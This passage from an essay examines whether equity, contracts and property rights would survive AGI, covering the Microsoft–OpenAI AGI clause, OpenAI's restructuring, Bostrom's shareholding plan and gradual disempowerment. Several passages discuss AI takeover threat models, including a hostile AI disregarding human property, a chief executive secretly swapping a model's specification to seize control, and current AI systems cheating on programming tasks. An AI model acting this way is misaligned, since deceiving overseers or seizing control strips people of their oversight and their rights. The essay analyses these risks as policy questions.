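|---|---|---|
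| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Sales through other cloud providers | Restricted, with models offered to developers only on Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Allowed for all products |

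The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, and so does The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. This is almost certainly right for the revenue share, but it is an inference for Microsoft's research rights, which the announcement doesn't cover.

An example shows why a company might prefer a fixed date. Suppose one firm owes another $1 billion a year, starting in 2027, until a panel verifies AGI. If the panel does so at the end of 2027, the total is $1 billion. If it waits until the end of 2032, the total is $6 billion. That $5 billion difference gives both firms a strong reason to spend heavily on influencing the panel. If the payments instead run through 2030, the total is $4 billion whatever AI can do by then, so the firms have nothing to dispute. But the contract then no longer adjusts to what AI can do, which was the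 purpose of the original condition.

The clause is good evidence that "AGI" is hard to use in a contract. Microsoft and OpenAI, two rich companies with excellent lawyers, tried a broad description, then a sum of money, then a panel, and finally used dates. That difficulty may not be why they dropped the condition, though. The Decoder cites a report that the immediate cause of the change was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would violate their agreement. They may have dropped the condition mainly because they were rewriting the rest of the agreement.

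We also don't know whether a court would have enforced the clause, since no judge interpreted it and the full contract isn't public. Both companies were doing well and still needed each other when they renegotiated. Microsoft owned a large part of OpenAI, so it stood to gain from OpenAI's success whatever happened to the licence. A supplier whose customer no longer needed it would be in a much worse position. A narrower condition, such as passing a fixed set of tests, might have lasted longer than one that depended on the word AGI.

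### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes a case for far more ambitious promises. It considers a period in which AI progress speeds up enormously, and argues that some good agreements are possible only while nobody knows the outcome. These would be lost if we postponed lasting agreements until we understood the outcome, as many people think best. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract against lightning only if they make it before lightning strikes.

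The main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each has 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control of almost everything. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

Forethought assumes that both governments value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. For a government with probability p of winning, the gamble is then as good as a guaranteed 10,000^p units. At even odds that is 100 units, while the deal gives the government 5,000, fifty times as many.

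The deal becomes harder to reach as one side becomes more likely to win, and a side that is certain to win has no reason to share. A side with a 95 percent chance of winning would want at least 6,310 units, while the other side would accept anything over 1.6. Both sides would accept an even split only if neither side's chance of winning exceeds about 92 percent.

The result depends heavily on how governments value resources. If every unit counted equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal, and neither side would sign. A government that saw second place as a disaster in itself, or equality with its rival as a defeat, might also refuse to sign.

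The obvious objection is that the stronger side will break the agreement when it no longer needs it, since the two governments, unlike Brennick and the foundry, have no court above them. A commenter on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the paper, points out that powerful parties have often broken their deals in the past. The paper concedes that sanctions and a bad reputation would do little to deter a state about to become unbeatable.

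The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how tempting cheating would be. Suppose a government has its 5,000 units and could try to seize everything, ending up with 10,000 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. On Forethought's assumption about values, it should try only if it is more than about 92 percent sure of success. If failure would still leave it with 2,500 units, 50 percent is enough. An agreement can therefore deter cheating without making it impossible, but only if both governments know that a failed attempt would leave them with very little. Leaders who overestimate their chances could still start a war they should have avoided.

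Forethought discusses several ways to discourage cheating. The two powers could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, much as the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections to check their arms treaties. This works only if each can see what the other is building, but a state might develop the decisive technology in secret. Each could also hand some power to AI systems that would punish its own government for breaking the deal, but the other side would have to verify that these systems would do so. They could also jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the terms, provided neither side could capture it.

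A more modest agreement could cover only the next twenty years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would turn out to be. But if both sides know the terms will soon be reopened, each has a reason to race for a stronger position before the talks. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. Its case for trying is reasonable, but the enforcement methods it most depends on don't exist yet.

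Individuals could make early deals as well. Suppose Bob fears poverty more than Annie does. He could promise her part of his gains if governments one day auction the right to use distant stars, and in return she could guarantee him a minimum amount if they don't. Two people could also bet on a moral question if one of them would have more use for money if a certain moral view were correct. An AI system they both trust would decide who was right.

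Going to court may not help Bob and Annie. If future resources are sold at auction, they can leave today's money with a third party and the winner can bid with it. The American government already auctions radio frequencies, and its first such auction raised over $600 million. If governments instead hand out new wealth as a windfall, today's money may be trivial by comparison, so Bob and Annie would have to promise income they don't have yet. Forethought notes that common-law courts generally won't enforce the transfer of income from a contract that doesn't yet exist. If people can't sell the new resources at all, Bob and Annie could trade only influence over how those resources are used, and most democracies ban the sale of votes.

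Some of these limits protect people. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal, or letting a later AI system cancel it if it was clearly unwise when they made it. The power to cancel would make promises less reliable, because anyone who lost out would have a reason to call the deal unwise. A simpler limit is a cap on how much of a future claim people can trade away. If the cap were a tenth, a Russian family would have kept nine-tenths of its voucher, but it would have had only a tenth of the money when it needed food.

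## What an equity grant promises and what it depends on

Russians could sell their privatisation vouchers on the day they received them, but employees with an equity grant usually wait years before they can sell anything. Their claim has to survive whatever happens in the meantime, which at an AI company may include the company replacing its own employees.

### From the offer letter to the money

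Equity grants come in several forms. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Restricted stock is a share that the employee receives at the start but has to give back if she leaves too early. A profit unit, which partnerships and LLCs use, pays her a part of any rise in the company's value above a threshold, usually its value on the day of the grant. If Brennick's shares stood at $20 on that day, 1,000 vested units of each kind would later be worth:

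| | Share price rises to $50 | Share price falls to $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Options to buy at $20 | $30,000 | Nothing |
| Restricted stock | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Profit units with a threshold of $20 | $30,000 | Nothing |

An employee with options also has to pay $20,000 for the shares, and many American companies give her only 90 days to do so after she leaves.

Brennick's four-year vesting period is standard at American start-ups. Under it, the engineer would keep half her grant if a machine took over her job now. Some grants include an acceleration clause, which makes the remaining shares vest at once if the company changes owners or dismisses the employee through no fault of her own. With that clause, she would keep all 1,000 shares. Companies mostly reserve it for executives, but anyone who expects automation has a good reason to ask for it.

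Even vested shares are hard to sell. The directors may have to approve any buyer, and the company may have a right of first refusal, which lets it buy the shares at the price an outsider has offered. Some agreements add a repurchase right, which lets the company buy back the shares of anyone who leaves. At a fair price of $50 a share, Brennick would pay the engineer $25,000 for her 500 shares. If the agreement instead sets the price at what she paid, say 10 cents a share, she would get $50.

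The engineer gets cash when the company pays a dividend, lists on a stock exchange, is sold or arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees at a set price. In a sale, other shareholders may be paid first. Brennick's investment fund, for example, may have put in $1 million on condition that it gets that money back before anyone else. If the whole company then sells for only $1 million, the engineer gets nothing for her shares.

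Her percentage also shrinks whenever the company issues new shares, which is called dilution. Take an engineer at a large AI company who holds 10,000 of its 100 million shares, or 0.01 percent. The company raises money five times, and each time the new shares make up 10 percent of the enlarged total. She still has 10,000 shares, but there are now about 169 million, so her percentage is

0.01% × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.0059%

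Recent funding rounds have diluted Microsoft's stake in OpenAI too. In October 2025, OpenAI put the stake at roughly 27 percent, or 32.5 percent excluding those rounds.

Dilution costs the engineer money only if the new investors pay too little for their shares. If her company was worth $10 billion when she joined, her shares were worth $1 million. If it is worth $1 trillion after the fifth round, her smaller stake is worth about $59 million. The grant's expected value to her today is that amount multiplied by the chance that someone will honour it. If that chance is 50 percent, the expected value is about $29.5 million.

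### What stands behind the share register

Suppose a larger company buys Brennick for $50 a share and pays everyone listed in the share register, but a clerk has left out the engineer. The directors can correct the entry but may refuse, perhaps because they would rather divide her $25,000 among themselves. Company law then lets her ask a court to correct the register and order payment. If the directors ignore the court, court officers can seize their property. The officers can do this because the state is stronger than anyone who resists, and it wants people to obey its courts.

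Events in ordinary business regularly test the first parts of this chain. After the food company Dole bought out its public shareholders in 2013, they won a settlement, and people with apparently valid papers claimed payment on about 49 million shares when only about 37 million existed. Boards sometimes issue themselves cheap shares at the expense of small shareholders, and courts hear those cases. Legislatures amend company law every year.

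The last part, a state that is able and willing to enforce, is rarely tested in a stable country, since the losing side nearly always pays without officers having to enforce the judgment. Revolutions have tested it, as in Russia after 1917, when shareholders lost their companies and no court in the country would give them back. But even that case differs from full labour substitution, because the new government still needed people to work in the factories.

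If AI fully replaced human labour and decisions, AI systems might keep the share register, run the board, decide the lawsuit and direct the officers who enforce the ruling. Today a dishonest director has to worry about a judge he doesn't control. If the same model did both jobs, a single fault or hidden instruction could affect both. Ownership might also become harder to prove if anyone could easily forge convincing records. And the state would have to protect owners whose work it no longer needed.

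The chance that someone honours the claim therefore probably depends on how the company became so valuable. For example, the engineer with 0.0059 percent might face two equally likely futures. In one, the economy still runs on human work, her company is worth $100 billion, and she has a 95 percent chance of being paid. In the other, AI does all the work, the company is worth $10 trillion, and her chance of being paid is 20 percent.

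Her shares would be worth about $5.9 million in the first future and $590 million in the second. Multiplying each value by its chance of being paid gives $5.6 million and $118 million, which average about $62 million. If she instead multiplied the average value by the average chance, she would get $171 million, nearly three times too much. About 95 percent of the correct figure comes from the second future, where her claim is less reliable. An employee who accepts a lower salary in return for such shares is relying on courts and governments at least as much as on her employer.

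### How OpenAI's equity changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, in which investors and employees could hold stakes (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's investors and employees all signed agreements, which opened with a large purple warning box, accepting that the company's mission came first even if they lost their whole stake. Only directors without a stake could vote on payouts. The company also said that, to avoid a dangerous race, it might merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if its investors then got nothing.

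In its operating agreement, OpenAI Global, LLC, a later entity in the same group, advised investors to think of their money as a donation. The company warned that it would be hard to predict what money would be good for once AGI existed. It was also free to reinvest all its cash and might never make a profit. It could therefore have kept its promise while paying investors nothing, leaving them little to sue over. The chance that a claim is honoured is separate from the chance that it pays anything, and this agreement gave investors reason to worry about both.

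Keeping vested equity can also depend on what an employee signs when leaving. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign, believing that this would cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

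No court ruled on the clause, so we don't know whether OpenAI could have enforced it, but people still signed to protect their equity. OpenAI also decided who could take part in its tender offers, which were the main way to turn the units into cash. By excluding a critic, it could have made their units nearly impossible to sell, even if it recorded every unit correctly.

The largest change came on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission alongside its commercial aims (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every holder now owned the same kind of ordinary stock, with no cap on how much it could rise in value. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and current and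 former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent.

*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against an earlier version of the plan, points out that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped these profits. Neither side could ignore those commitments on its own, but the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, and the public, which was supposed to benefit from the profits above the caps, was not a party.

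Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* says that the nonprofit's share of profits below the caps had reportedly shrunk to 2 percent, because OpenAI kept selling capped shares to investors and giving them to employees. If the caps added up to a hypothetical $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received 2 percent of all payouts until the other holders had received their $1 trillion, and all payouts after that.

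| Total ever paid out | Nonprofit's part with the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.35 trillion. Full labour substitution could make a company that rich, so the old caps would have mattered most in that case. The Foundation does have some protection, because it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Those shares would dilute all other shareholders, including employees.

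### Who could bargain

Several parties had something OpenAI needed. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank would approve a $22.5 billion funding round only if OpenAI restructured. Microsoft supported the restructuring in a new agreement that also committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

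The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain for the public because they can enforce the duties of a charity's directors. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes that the company made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general. The plan that *Not for Private Gain* opposed would have taken control from the nonprofit. In the final version, the nonprofit Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* reports that the whole negotiation, which also involved lawyers and bankers, took 18 months.

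An employee with a 0.01 percent stake could not have stopped any of this, although the end of the caps probably made her richer. Employees had been much more powerful when they acted together in November 2023. After the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. They won because OpenAI could not operate without them, although their shares gave them no right to choose the chief executive.

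If AI fully replaced human labour, that threat would have no force. Employees would still have whatever rights their contracts and company law gave them, but the company would have no reason to offer more. OpenAI's retreat in 2024 is therefore less reassuring, because the company still had to recruit and keep researchers who were reading the news. If a company no longer needed such researchers, its former employees would have to rely on a lawsuit.

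### Whether shares would mean anything after AGI

Some people think that money invested before AGI will decide who is rich forever. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out the reasoning. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can work their way up. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone also earns the same return on their investments. A person with $10 million and a person with $10,000 might both become a thousand times richer, but the first would still have a thousand times as much as the second.

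The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if property survives. Someone who has to live on her savings can't reinvest all of them, so she would fall behind people who can, even at the same rate of return. People with better access to private companies would also earn more. The most serious objection is that the shares may not survive at all. Some enthusiasts talk about exchanging OpenAI shares for galaxies, and critics find this absurd.

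The critics start from the fact that property depends on power. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, but it didn't protect them from the Spanish. A chief executive with a superhuman AI system that obeyed only him would be very unlikely to resign just because the board had the legal right to remove him. An AI system with its own goals would have even less reason to respect shareholders' rights. It might also take people's property legally, by persuading them to sign it away. AI systems might find it useful to respect one another's property, but they wouldn't necessarily respect humans' property.

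The critics argue that a hostile AI would ignore the shares, and that an AI that cared about everyone might ignore them too. It would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it took over.

Alexander has defended a possibility between these two. AI companies now train their systems to follow a written specification that requires them to help users and obey the law. If that method keeps working, very capable systems would also defer to some corporate board, and later probably to the government. Present institutions could then gradually turn into future ones, and money might keep its value, partly because the people in charge would be rich and partly because nobody would have time to design something else. To seize control, a chief executive would have to replace the specification secretly, with months of help from the staff who train the models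 and without anyone telling the government. Alexander compares this to a hospital director trying to get the hospital to poison the patients he dislikes.

Some of the replies to him are strong. Current AI systems sometimes cheat on programming tasks despite their specifications, so training may not produce the obedience he assumes. A chief executive could fill the important posts with loyal people over several years, as Stalin did, without needing a sudden conspiracy. The company as a whole could also turn its AI against everyone else's interests without deceiving its own staff.

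Alexander imagines that control might pass to a committee of officials and business leaders. Many of the largest shareholders would not be on it, and it could divide the gains among its members or among citizens. It might choose to divide them according to the share register, because the register already exists and has legal standing. But the committee would make that decision, and a holder of 0.0059 percent could do little to influence it.

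Alexander's argument shows that the critics are wrong to treat the shares' survival as impossible, though he claimed only that it is one scenario among many. His argument also suggests that the engineer's shares are safer if her company's AI has written instructions to obey courts, if outsiders can check that the training follows those instructions, and if no single person can change them.

### Owning everything and still losing control

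Even if everyone respects the share register, owners may not keep control of the economy. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, assumes peace, slow change and human ownership of all capital at the start. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics but still lost its dominant position over the next century or two.

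They owned farmland, while the fastest growth came from factories and railways. Millidge argues that index funds, which try to own a little of everything, would not fully solve this problem because they mostly hold companies that are already large, while much of the growth in a technological revolution goes to new ones. No fund holds every start-up, and some of the best start-ups fund their growth from their own profits and hardly need investors.

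For example, suppose established companies are worth 99 units and new ones are worth 1 unit. An investor owns 1 percent of every established company, which is 0.99 percent of the economy. The established companies then double in value to 198 units, and the new ones grow to 500. The investor's holding has doubled, but it is now 0.28 percent of the economy.

Owners also fail to capture everything their capital produces. A lender or landlord who doesn't know how profitable a new business will be can't charge it the highest price it would pay, so the business keeps part of the gain. If AI systems can own property, some of that gain becomes theirs, and they can invest it. Suppose humans own everything, the economy doubles in each period, and half the growth on human capital goes to AI systems, which keep all the growth on their own. Human wealth then grows by 50 percent per period while the economy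 grows by 100 percent, so after n periods the human share is

(1.5 / 2)ⁿ

After ten periods, humans are about 58 times richer than at the start but own less than 6 percent of the economy. If only 1 percent of the growth leaked, they would still own about 95 percent. The argument therefore depends on who receives the leaked growth and on how large the leak is, which nobody can measure yet. If the law doesn't allow AI systems to own anything, the leaked growth goes to other people, such as founders and managers, so humanity's total share doesn't fall even though our engineer's does.

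Millidge thinks control would weaken before ownership did. Investors already know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone who owns shares in a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. If AI managers worked faster and knew more, shareholders might keep the formal authority to dismiss them but have almost no idea when to use it. He expects most people could still live very well. So that people also keep control, he would prevent AI systems from becoming able to copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially without human direction.

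On the forum LessWrong, some readers of Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others answered that this average includes the families that kept their titles but leaves out those that lost everything in revolutions and land reforms. Both can be right, since a family can stay rich and still lose its power, which is the outcome Millidge predicts.

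A better objection is that aristocrats had to rely on industrialists with interests of their own. If humans had fully loyal AI systems that were as capable as any others, those systems could find the new companies, invest in them and supervise their managers. The owners would then be much less ignorant and would lose much less value. This answers most of Millidge's argument, but only if someone learns how to make such systems loyal without making them less competitive.

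### Bostrom's plan to rely on shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants to use shareholding to make the arrival of AGI safer. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, with shares open to buyers worldwide. He considers this close to the present situation, and his main practical point is that governments should not move further from it, for example by nationalising the companies.

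His most detailed version involves a single American company. Foreign governments and their citizens may buy its shares, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The American government promises not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits, and the company spreads its data centres across several countries. If Washington broke its promise, the other governments could seize the equipment on their territory.

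Bostrom relies on property law because it is old and people are used to it, whereas a new international body would have to establish itself from nothing. He also expects wide ownership to protect the shares, because politicians and foreign leaders with money in the company would have a reason to oppose confiscation. A rival state that owns part of the company would also have slightly less reason to race against it. A purely American government project, by contrast, would leave out about 96 percent of the world's population.

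Shareholders' voting power can still be far out of proportion to the share of the company they own. Bostrom gives an example in which different classes of shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the public held a million shares with one vote each and the founders held 10,000 shares with 1,000 votes each, the founders would own about 1 percent of the company but have about 91 percent of the votes.

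He acknowledges the danger of confiscation. Arms manufacturers protect themselves partly by placing factories, and therefore jobs, in politically important districts. An AGI company would create few jobs for its size, and voters might blame it for destroying theirs. Its enormous profits would also tempt any government short of money. Full substitution would therefore raise both the value of the shares and the risk of losing them.

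The proposal is somewhat circular, because the shareholders are supposed to protect the property law that protects them. That can work as long as some of them have other sources of power. A government that owns 10 percent of the company and has a data centre within its borders can retaliate if someone cancels its shares. A retired engineer with 0.0059 percent can't, so she would depend on powerful owners who want to protect everyone's shares, not just their own. Bostrom offers his model only for the period before full superintelligence, and leaves later arrangements to people who will know more, perhaps with help from AI advisers.

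## Why states honour property and promises, and what changes without wages

A retired engineer with a tiny stake in an AI company could not stop her government from cancelling her shares. Brennick's founders are hardly safer today, since they could not resist the state's police. Yet stable governments rarely seize companies, and they keep paying interest to lenders who can't force them to. The usual explanations for this restraint are based on economies that needed people's work.

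### Why a ruler repays a loan

A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, consider a king who has borrowed money. No court can make him repay, but he may do so anyway because he wants to borrow again.

Suppose he owes £100,000, and being able to borrow is worth £20,000 a year to him. If he values each year at 90 percent of the year before, his future loans are worth

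£20,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = £180,000

so he repays. In a war that he may not survive, he might value each year at only half the year before. The future loans are then worth £20,000, and he keeps the money. He would also keep it in peacetime if he found a second lender who could supply three-quarters of what he needs. Defaulting on the first lender would then cost him only £5,000 a year, or £45,000 in total.

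Kings behaved both ways. North and Weingast describe a long history of defaults during major wars. They also report that Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Philip IV of France took the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances. A ruler can therefore break his promises to one group while still depending on another.

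England's Stuart kings obtained most of their loans by threats. The Crown borrowed £111,891 for a year in 1604–05 and still owed £20,363 of it at the end of 1609. After the revolution of 1688, judges became independent of the Crown, and the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements. Parliament had good reason to refuse because it represented people with wealth. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now trusted the state. An expensive war with France also gave the government more reason to borrow, but the Stuarts had needed money too, and few people would lend it to them willingly.

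North and Weingast call such an arrangement self-enforcing because the main parties still gain from keeping it after they make it. Most English people were not among those parties. They had no vote and had lent the Crown nothing, and the settlement of 1688 promised them very little.

### Why elites extended the vote

Western countries gave many more people the vote in the nineteenth century, and large programmes of redistribution followed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Paying the protesters would have been simpler, but a payment during a crisis doesn't guarantee another one after the protests end.

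For example, suppose a successful uprising would be worth $5,000 to each worker, but workers can organise one only once in ten years. The elite offers each of them $1,000 now and promises $1,000 in each of the next nine years. If the workers believed this, the offer would be worth $10,000 and they would accept it. But the elite has no reason to pay in years when the workers can't revolt, so the workers count only on the first $1,000, and they revolt. If the elite gives them the vote instead of a promise, they can elect a government that taxes the elite every year.

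The elite could still try to take the vote back in a year without unrest. Removing the vote is harder than cancelling a payment, because the workers' representatives help run the government. The workers can also stop the factories. If machines ran the factories, the workers would have to rely on their representatives alone.

### What workers can withhold

Governments get much of their money from people's work. In 2022, taxes on companies made up only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Drago and Laine, *The Intelligence Curse*, 2025). A government that depends on taxes from workers has a financial reason to keep them healthy and teach them to read.

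A government could still raise revenue if wages disappeared. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income. Workers get 60 and pay 30 percent in tax, while owners of capital get 40 and pay 15 percent, so the government collects 18 + 6 = 24. If all the income went to owners of capital, still taxed at 15 percent, the government would collect 15. If automation also made the economy ten times as large, it would collect 150. But all of that revenue would come from owners of capital, and teaching workers' children to read would no longer increase it.

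Workers can also strike, as OpenAI's employees in effect threatened to do in 2023. In the example economy built on Restrepo's model, a strike by everyone cut output by half at the start, but a strike after compute had grown cut it by only a thousandth. Finally, people can leave. A country that treats its engineers badly may lose them to its neighbours, but this matters much less if the country no longer needs engineers.

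Labour gives people power only if they are free to withhold it. Russian landowners needed their serfs so badly that the law tied the serfs to the land. Being needed can lead to better treatment or to more coercion, depending on whether workers can organise, refuse and go elsewhere.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as these systems stop needing human participation, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep these systems roughly aligned with human interests in two ways. People influence them openly, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and also by being indispensable to them. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every economy so far has needed people.

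Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Cafés sell coffee to people because people have wages to spend. If most income went to AI companies and the systems they run, businesses would produce more of what those buyers want, such as data centres. People might grow richer but have less and less say over what the economy makes. In a worse case, AI companies could outbid people for land and energy. A firm that kept humans in charge out of caution would risk losing its customers to one that didn't.

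Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that ruins the community that holds it usually disappears with it, which limits how harmful a lasting belief can be. If AI systems wrote most texts and other AI systems read them, ideas could spread without helping any human. The evidence for this is thin so far. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of instructions can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The pattern passed from one AI system to others, but its spread still depended on human attention, because people posted the conversations that they found interesting.

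States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need was a main reason states became more responsive to their citizens. A state that no longer needed its citizens could keep holding elections, but it would lose less by ignoring the results.

Using one system to fix another is hard because the remedy moves the problem. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, and the government no longer depends on them. People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

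### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that this account leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls it technologically deterministic because in this account society responds to AI but hardly ever changes its course. Its feedback always makes things worse, but people have often organised against changes that hurt them.

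People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Workers who expect to lose their jobs could likewise strike or vote for a new party while employers still need them. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval set off by the mere prospect of advanced AI.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend part of their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. That is plausible, but they don't show that the companies would usually win. Jedlička doesn't show that the workers would win either, and claims only that there are more possible futures than the gradual accounts allow. His argument makes timing important, because a general strike is a strong threat only until machines can do the strikers'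 work.

Another objection is that governments already support many people whose work they don't need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. This is evidence against the idea that support must end when labour loses its value. But most pensioners used to work, and today's workers agree to pay them partly because they expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, the support would have to come from machine owners who never expected to need it.

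Researchers also disagree about how likely the bad outcome is. Kulveit and colleagues see a substantial risk. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) examines a similar future, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but calls it a tail risk, meaning one that is unlikely but very bad.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already live largely on money that their citizens don't earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. Oil states often neglect schools and businesses because they can pay their bills without them. Drago and Laine argue that AI would put every government in this position, and they call the loss of incentive when governments and companies get their income from AI the "intelligence curse".

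But oil states differ widely. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s.

| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
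| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Resource income alone can't explain that difference. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did. This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote, except that the sultan could still stop paying. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

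Norway is the best-known success. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen, and living standards are among the highest in the world. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

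The evidence is encouraging for rich democracies, which would enter an AI economy with institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's. But no government has yet been able to do without human labour. Oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, so Norway still needs its workers. Even Saudi Arabia, which gets 75 percent of its revenue from oil, needs people to run its wells and staff its ministries.

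The correlation between oil and bad government also overstates the effect of oil, because bad government can cause dependence on oil as well as result from it. A corrupt government may drive out every other business, leaving oil as the country's only source of income.

AI income might differ from oil income in helpful and harmful ways. An oil field stays valuable whoever owns it, but an AI company can lose its customers within months to a rival with a better model. If competition keeps prices low, much of the gain goes to the buyers of AI services, so a small group would find it harder to capture that gain. But oil runs out, which gives a sensible ruler a reason to educate people for other work, and a government with AI income would not have that reason.

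### Inequality once capital does the work

Even a government that respected everyone's property might preside over extreme inequality. Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate for as long as nothing interrupts it. In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revived his argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, though they think he was wrong about the past, when machines needed people to run them. If Brennick buys a third lathe but has only two machinists, the extra lathe earns little. As owners accumulate lathes, the return on each one falls and machinists' wages rise, which limits inequality. Once robots can run the lathes, a third one earns as much as the first, and this limit on inequality disappears.

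Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the United States:

| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Publicly traded shares | Above 0.9 |

The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 percent. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now. Trammell and Patel expect income to become even more unequal than that, because about half of what poorer Americans own is housing, and an AI company has no use for an old house in Kansas City. The fastest growth may also come from private start-ups, whose shares most people can't buy. Private firms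 already account for 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

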